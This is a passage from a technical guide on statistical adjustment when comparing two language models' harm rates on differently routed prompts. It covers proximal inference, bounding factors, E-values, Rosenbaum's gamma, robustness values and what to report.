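Running many reference models is expensive, so some researchers predict difficulty from the prompt. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that a model's average score on part of a benchmark is confounded with the difficulty of that part. It describes a separate model trained to predict a question's difficulty from its content, so researchers can adjust for difficulty without first collecting many models' responses to each new question.

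A predictor of this kind must be quite good before it helps. In the example, B's odds of harm are 2.34 times A's, and judging by R's results, B's prompts raise the odds by a factor of 3.38. If the predictor detected half of that difference on the log scale, B's adjusted odds would still be 1.27 times A's. It would have to detect about 70% for the two models to tie. Predictors are most likely to miss new forms of disguise, which are absent from their training data and may be what distinguishes the two sets of prompts.

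Evaluators cannot safely rely on human estimates of difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. An evaluator should therefore run a reference model on a few hundred random prompts from each set and check whether the predicted difference in difficulty matches the observed one.

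### Two proxies for a hidden feature

Proximal inference uses two imperfect proxies for a hidden confounder. Wang Miao, Zhi Geng and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen set out conditions for it in 2018. Applied to a hidden kind of prompt, they are roughly these:

- Among prompts of the same kind that went to the same model, the first proxy is unrelated to harm.
- Among prompts of the same kind, the second proxy is unrelated to the first proxy and to which model answered.
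- Both proxies vary with the hidden kind, and each has at least as many values as there are kinds.
- The hidden kind and the recorded features together account for all the confounding.

Suppose two people label the example's prompts independently, and each is right 80% of the time. Adjusting for one of these labels left B looking 4.1 points worse, as the previous section showed. Using both recovers the correct answer. For model A, the log would contain the following:

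| First label | A's prompts | A's harm rate | Share with a second label of "disguised" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 320 | 11.0% | 50.0% |
| Blunt | 680 | 3.06% | 23.5% |

The evaluator looks for two numbers, one for each value of the second label, whose weighted averages reproduce the two harm rates:

0.500 × h(disguised) + 0.500 × h(blunt) = 11.0%

0.235 × h(disguised) + 0.765 × h(blunt) = 3.06%

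The solution is 26% for "disguised" and −4% for "blunt". These values cancel the errors in the second label, and one can be negative because they are not harm rates. Half of the 2,000 pooled prompts have "disguised" as their second label, so A's rate on the even mix is 0.5 × 26 − 0.5 × 4 = 11%. The same steps give 8% for B. The evaluator doesn't need to know how accurate the labels are, so experts don't have to relabel a sample as they did for the earlier correction.

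Independent errors are hard to guarantee. If the second labeller copied the first on a random half of the prompts, B would look 2.6 points worse than A, and if it always copied, the result would be the same as with one label. Using two language models as labellers could bias the comparison in a similar way if both overlook the same disguises. The method also amplifies sampling noise, because it divides by the difference between 50% and 23.5%. Finally, two-valued labels are not enough if prompts have many degrees of difficulty.

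Epidemiologists have used proximal inference to reanalyse observational studies, for example of a heart procedure, but these are not a strong test of the method because the true effect is unknown. The method's main advantage here is that it lets the gap between A and B vary with the hidden kind, whereas the anchored odds ratio assumes that each model's ratio to the reference is the same across hidden kinds. An evaluator who can run reference models will usually find the anchored comparison easier to check, since adding a second or third reference model shows whether the result depends on which one is used.

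## How strong a hidden difference would have to be

A sensitivity analysis shows how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn the result, though it doesn't remove that confounding. Unlike reference models and proxies, it needs no extra responses or labels, which an evaluator may be unable to get. In the running example, adjusting for the kind of prompt gave harm rates of 11% for A and 8% for B on the even mix. Suppose A's prompts were more skilful than B's prompts of the same kind, but nobody recorded the skill that went into each prompt. Some of A's extra harm would then come from its prompts, and if the difference in skill were large enough, B would be no safer than A.

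### The bounding factor

Consider prompts of one kind, and suppose the two models are equally safe on them. Skilful prompts draw harm g times as often as clumsy ones, and they are a times as common among A's prompts as among B's. If a share p of A's prompts are skilful, the share of B's is p/a, and A's harm rate divided by B's is

[1 + (g − 1) × p] / [1 + (g − 1) × p / a]

This false ratio grows with p, so it is largest when all of A's prompts are skilful. Setting p to 1 gives

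largest false ratio = (a × g) / (a + g − 1)

For example, if a and g are both 2, all of A's prompts are skilful and half of B's are. A's harm rate is then 1.33 times B's, even though the models behave identically.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, call this largest ratio the bounding factor. They prove that the same limit holds for a hidden feature with any number of values, for several hidden features at once, and for a feature that affects one model more than the other. In the general case, a is the largest ratio between the shares of A's and B's prompts that have the same value of the feature, and g is the largest ratio between the harm rates for any two values, with either model. The proof replaces the hidden feature with a two-valued one whose harm rates are the highest and lowest of the original rates.

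Dividing the observed ratio by the bounding factor gives the lowest value the true ratio could have. The adjusted ratio of A's harm rate to B's is 11/8, or 1.375.

| a | g | Bounding factor | Lowest ratio of A to B | Gap (B − A) in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.22 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.03 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.03 | −0.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.88 | +1.0 |

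The division is exact only within one kind of prompt, so the last column uses Ding and VanderWeele's separate bounds for differences. These combine each model's observed rate on its own prompts with the worst case for the prompts that went to the other model. A answered 20% of the disguised prompts it received, so with a factor of 1.33 its true rate on all of them could be as low as 20% × (0.2 + 0.8/1.33) = 16%. B's could be as high as 15% × (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.33) = 16%. The same steps for blunt prompts give 1.9% for A and 1.27% for B. B therefore still leads by 0.3 points on the even mix, entirely because of the blunt prompts.

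### The E-value

Setting a equal to g and solving for the value that brings an observed ratio R down to 1 gives the E-value:

E = R + √[R × (R − 1)]

For R = 1.375, this is 2.09. A hidden feature could account for B's whole advantage if it were 2.09 times as common among A's prompts of each kind and multiplied the harm rate by 2.09. If one number were smaller, the other would have to be larger. A feature only 1.5 times as common among A's prompts would have to multiply the harm rate by 5.5. Neither number can be below 1.375, however large the other is.

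Jerome Cornfield and colleagues derived an earlier version of that last condition when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. In the data, which Ding and VanderWeele revisit, smokers had 10.73 times the risk of non-smokers. Cornfield's condition required both of the gene's associations to be at least 10.73, whereas the E-value is 20.95. The 2.09 in the running example is much lower, and a hidden feature far weaker than disguise could erase B's lead. Disguise, which the evaluator recorded, is four times as common among B's prompts as among A's and multiplies harm by 10 for A and 15 for B.

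After allowing for sampling error, an even weaker hidden difference could make the data consistent with a tie. With 1,000 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.007 to 1.88, and the E-value for its lower end is only 1.09. (The interval for the gap in points, from −6.1 to +0.2, already includes a tie because it uses a slightly different approximation.) With 10,000 prompts per model in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.25 to 1.52, and the E-value for its lower end would be 1.80. More prompts would bring that E-value closer to 2.09 but never above it.

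The formula uses the larger harm rate divided by the smaller, but many regressions report an odds ratio instead. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the odds ratio directly if the outcome occurs in fewer than 15% of cases, and its square root otherwise. In the earlier example with harm rates of 35% and 65%, the odds ratio was 3.4, and its square root, 1.86, matches the ratio of the rates.

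### Rosenbaum's gamma

Paul Rosenbaum's method is for matched data. Suppose an evaluator has paired A's prompts with B's prompts of the same kind, and the models are equally safe. If matching removed all the confounding, then in pairs with exactly one harmful response, that response is as likely to be A's as B's. If a hidden feature multiplies one prompt's odds of having gone to A, relative to its partner's, by up to Γ (gamma), the chance that the harmful response is A's can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ). The evaluator raises Γ from 1 until the observed excess of harm from A is no longer statistically significant.

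With 10,000 prompts per model, the running example yields 4,000 pairs. About 640 of them have exactly one harmful response, and model A produced it in 380 of those (59%). The result stops being significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.28. A hidden feature of that strength could raise A's expected share to 56%, and chance could explain the difference between 56% and 59%. This value of Γ isn't comparable with the E-value of 1.80, because Rosenbaum's method allows the hidden feature to predict harm almost perfectly and limits only its effect on the assignment.

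Kireyev used gamma in RAW, his study of whether users write again after a refusal. There it measures how much a hidden feature would have to multiply the odds of refusal between matched conversations. He regards 3 or more as strong and less than 1.5 as only suggestive. Six of his 13 main cells exceed 3 under at least one form of matching:

| Cell | Matched on | Gamma | AIPW estimate in points (95% interval) |
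|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Text and risk score | 6.34 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, general traffic | Risk score | 4.94 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| Vicuna-33b | Risk score | 4.22 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | Text and risk score | 3.31 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | Text and risk score | 3.21 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Koala-13b | Risk score | 3.13 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |

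Two of the six, GPT-4o-mini and Koala-13b, have no clear effect in Kireyev's main analysis. For GPT-4o-mini, matching on the risk score alone gave an effect of −13.1 points, and matching on the text as well gave −1.5. The effect probably shrank mostly because the first match paired prompts with little in common, though the second also kept a different set of conversations. A gamma of 4.94 is therefore little reassurance about that cell. Gammas near 1 don't show that a hidden confounder exists, since Kireyev attributes most of them to a shortage of informative pairs.

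### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a hidden feature by how much variation it explains. Let R_D be the share of the variation in assignment that it explains after the recorded features have explained what they can. Let R_Y be the corresponding share for harm, after the recorded features and the model. In a linear regression, the size of the bias is

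bias = (s_Y / s_D) × √[R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D)]

where s_Y and s_D are the standard deviations of the unexplained parts of harm and assignment. The robustness value is the share at which a feature with R_Y equal to R_D would reduce the gap to zero. The method doesn't require the hidden feature to follow any particular distribution, and it also covers several hidden features acting together.

In the running example, s_Y is 0.275, s_D is 0.4, and the robustness value is 4.3%. With 10,000 prompts per model, the robustness value for the near end of the confidence interval is 2.9%.

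Cinelli and Hazlett suggest judging whether 4.3% is large by comparing it with what recorded features explain. Whether a prompt is disguised explains 36% of the variation in which model answered, but only 5.1% of the variation in harm. The second figure is low because most of the variation in a mark of 0 or 1 is luck, even when one kind of prompt is at least ten times as dangerous as the other. A hidden feature that explained 4.3% of the remaining variation in each would therefore be nearly as important as disguise for harm, but only about an eighth as important for which model answered. A hidden feature that matched disguise's 5.1% for harm would need to explain only about 3.6% of the remaining variation in which model answered to erase B's lead.

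*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the method beyond linear regression and gives an example of a fragile result. In an analysis of how demand responds to price, the robustness values were about 1% and 2%. The paper concludes that leftover variation in people's true incomes could plausibly overturn the findings.

### When one model has no data

All these methods assume that both models answered some prompts of each kind. Suppose 10% of the target prompts contain images, and the router sent all of them to A, whose harm rate on them is 12%. The other 90% are the even mix. A's overall rate is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 12% = 11.1%. B's rate on image prompts could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall rate is between 7.2% and 17.2%. B's overall rate minus A's is therefore between −3.9 and +6.1 points, so we cannot tell from the data which model is safer.

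This range is 10 points wide because there is no data for B on 10% of the target. A defensible ceiling on B's harm rate in that 10% would narrow the range, whereas more data on the other 90% would not. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes the general approach of making an explicit assumption about the missing outcomes and varying it over a plausible range. If B's rate on images is at most 30%, twice its rate on disguised prompts, its overall rate is at most 10.2% and it is safer than A by at least 0.9 points. The evaluator can also report the break-even rate on images, which is 39%. B is safer overall if its rate is below that.

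B's record on text isn't enough to justify a ceiling on its harm rate for images, because a model can handle text well and images badly. If B is still available, the best way to set the ceiling is to run a small test. Even with only 30 randomly chosen image prompts, if none produced a harmful response, B's harm rate on images would be below about 10% with 95% confidence.

The same reasoning gives bounds that assume nothing about hidden confounding. Each model answered half of the 2,000 prompts in the running example, so the other half of its responses are missing. A's rate on the whole pool is between 2.8% and 52.8%, and B's is between 6.1% and 56.1%. The gap, B's rate minus A's, could be from −46.7 to +53.3 points. These bounds are always 100 points wide and include zero, so any conclusion about which model is safer requires assuming some limit on the hidden confounding.

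### Objections

Calculating an E-value takes one line of arithmetic, and researchers often report one without considering what the hidden feature might be. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a study of pre-eclampsia, calls a result with an E-value of 1.73 "moderately robust". *Internal Migration, Mealtime Social Disconnection, and Alcohol Use*, a study of students' diets, uses the same phrase for values from 2.04 to 3.94. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) misinterprets an E-value of 2.38 as a multiple of the strength of the measured confounders. An E-value refers to associations that remain after adjustment for the recorded covariates, as *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) explains.

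The E-value scale also makes small effects look more robust than they are. In *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), a mortality ratio of 1.089 between two levels of air pollution has an E-value of 1.40.

More seriously, the E-value depends only on the size of the ratio, so a badly biased comparison can have a high E-value. In the running example, B's unadjusted harm rate is 2.18 times A's, which gives an E-value of 3.8. The adjusted comparison has an E-value of only 2.09. Anyone who chose the comparison with the higher E-value would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

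Defenders of the E-value usually reply that the fault lies in how researchers report it. VanderWeele and Mathur, in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, ask researchers to discuss specific hidden confounders and compare the E-value with the associations of measured covariates, or with those that earlier studies found for the missing confounder. This would have worked for the unadjusted comparison. An evaluator who suspected disguise, and knew roughly how strong it was, would have calculated a bounding factor of about 3 and seen that disguise could explain a ratio of 2.18.

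But recorded features may be a poor guide to how strong a hidden one could be. If the log contained only the length of each prompt, and length hardly mattered, disguise could easily be ten times as important as length, even though that multiple might seem far-fetched. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that the relative importance of hidden and recorded variables can be defined in many ways, each leading to a different check. Weak features can also add up. Twelve independent ones, each 1.2 times as common among A's prompts and each multiplying harm by 1.2, could together account for the whole ratio of 1.375.

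Evaluators of language models can answer this objection better than most researchers, because they can often run a reference model on both sets of prompts and see whether A's are harder than B's within each kind. Without such evidence, somebody has to judge how large a bias is plausible, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) acknowledges. Ding and VanderWeele's inequality needs no assumptions about the hidden feature, but they accept that choosing values for a and g is an assumption.

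The bounds can also be too pessimistic. A hidden feature with a and g both equal to 2 produces a false ratio of 1.33 only if all of A's prompts have it. If 20% of A's prompts and 10% of B's had it, the false ratio would be 1.09. A low E-value therefore doesn't show that a result is wrong. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives bounds that need one fewer parameter and can be tighter.

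Hidden confounding may favour either model. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes the common practice of arguing informally about its direction. In the running example, B received most of the disguised prompts and, for the same reason, may also have received the most skilful ones, in which case its true lead is larger than 3 points. This argument is reasonable but easy to abuse, because an evaluator who hopes B is safer will find it convincing.

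### What to print beside an adjusted difference

Ding and VanderWeele ask every observational study to report at least how much confounding would reduce the estimate, and how much would reduce its confidence interval, to include no effect. They consider a table of many values of a and g more informative, and recommend that it go up to at least 5 for each. For the running example with 10,000 prompts per model, a short version could look like this:

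| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjusted gap (B − A) | −3.0 points (95% interval −4.0 to −2.0) |
| Adjusted ratio (A to B) | 1.375 (1.25 to 1.52) |
| E-value | 2.09 for the estimate, 1.80 for the near end of the interval |
| Robustness value | 4.3% for the estimate, 2.9% for the near end of the interval |
| Yardstick | Leaving out the kind of prompt moves the gap by 9.6 points |
| Main suspect | Writers' skill, which nobody recorded |
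| Target prompts that only one model answered | None |

If space is short, one of the two sensitivity measures is enough, either the E-value for ratios of harm rates or the robustness value for linear regressions. Readers who find both obscure may prefer the G-value, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes as the distance from zero effect to the nearer end of the confidence interval. Here it is 2 points, so a hidden bias of that size against A would make a tie plausible. None of these measures covers judge errors or different counting rules, which need separate checks.

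The report should also state the result in words, for example: "B's harm rate was 3 points lower than A's after we adjusted for the kind of prompt. Unusually skilful prompts could explain this difference if, within each kind, they were about 2.1 times as common among A's prompts as among B's and led to harm about 2.1 times as often as other prompts."
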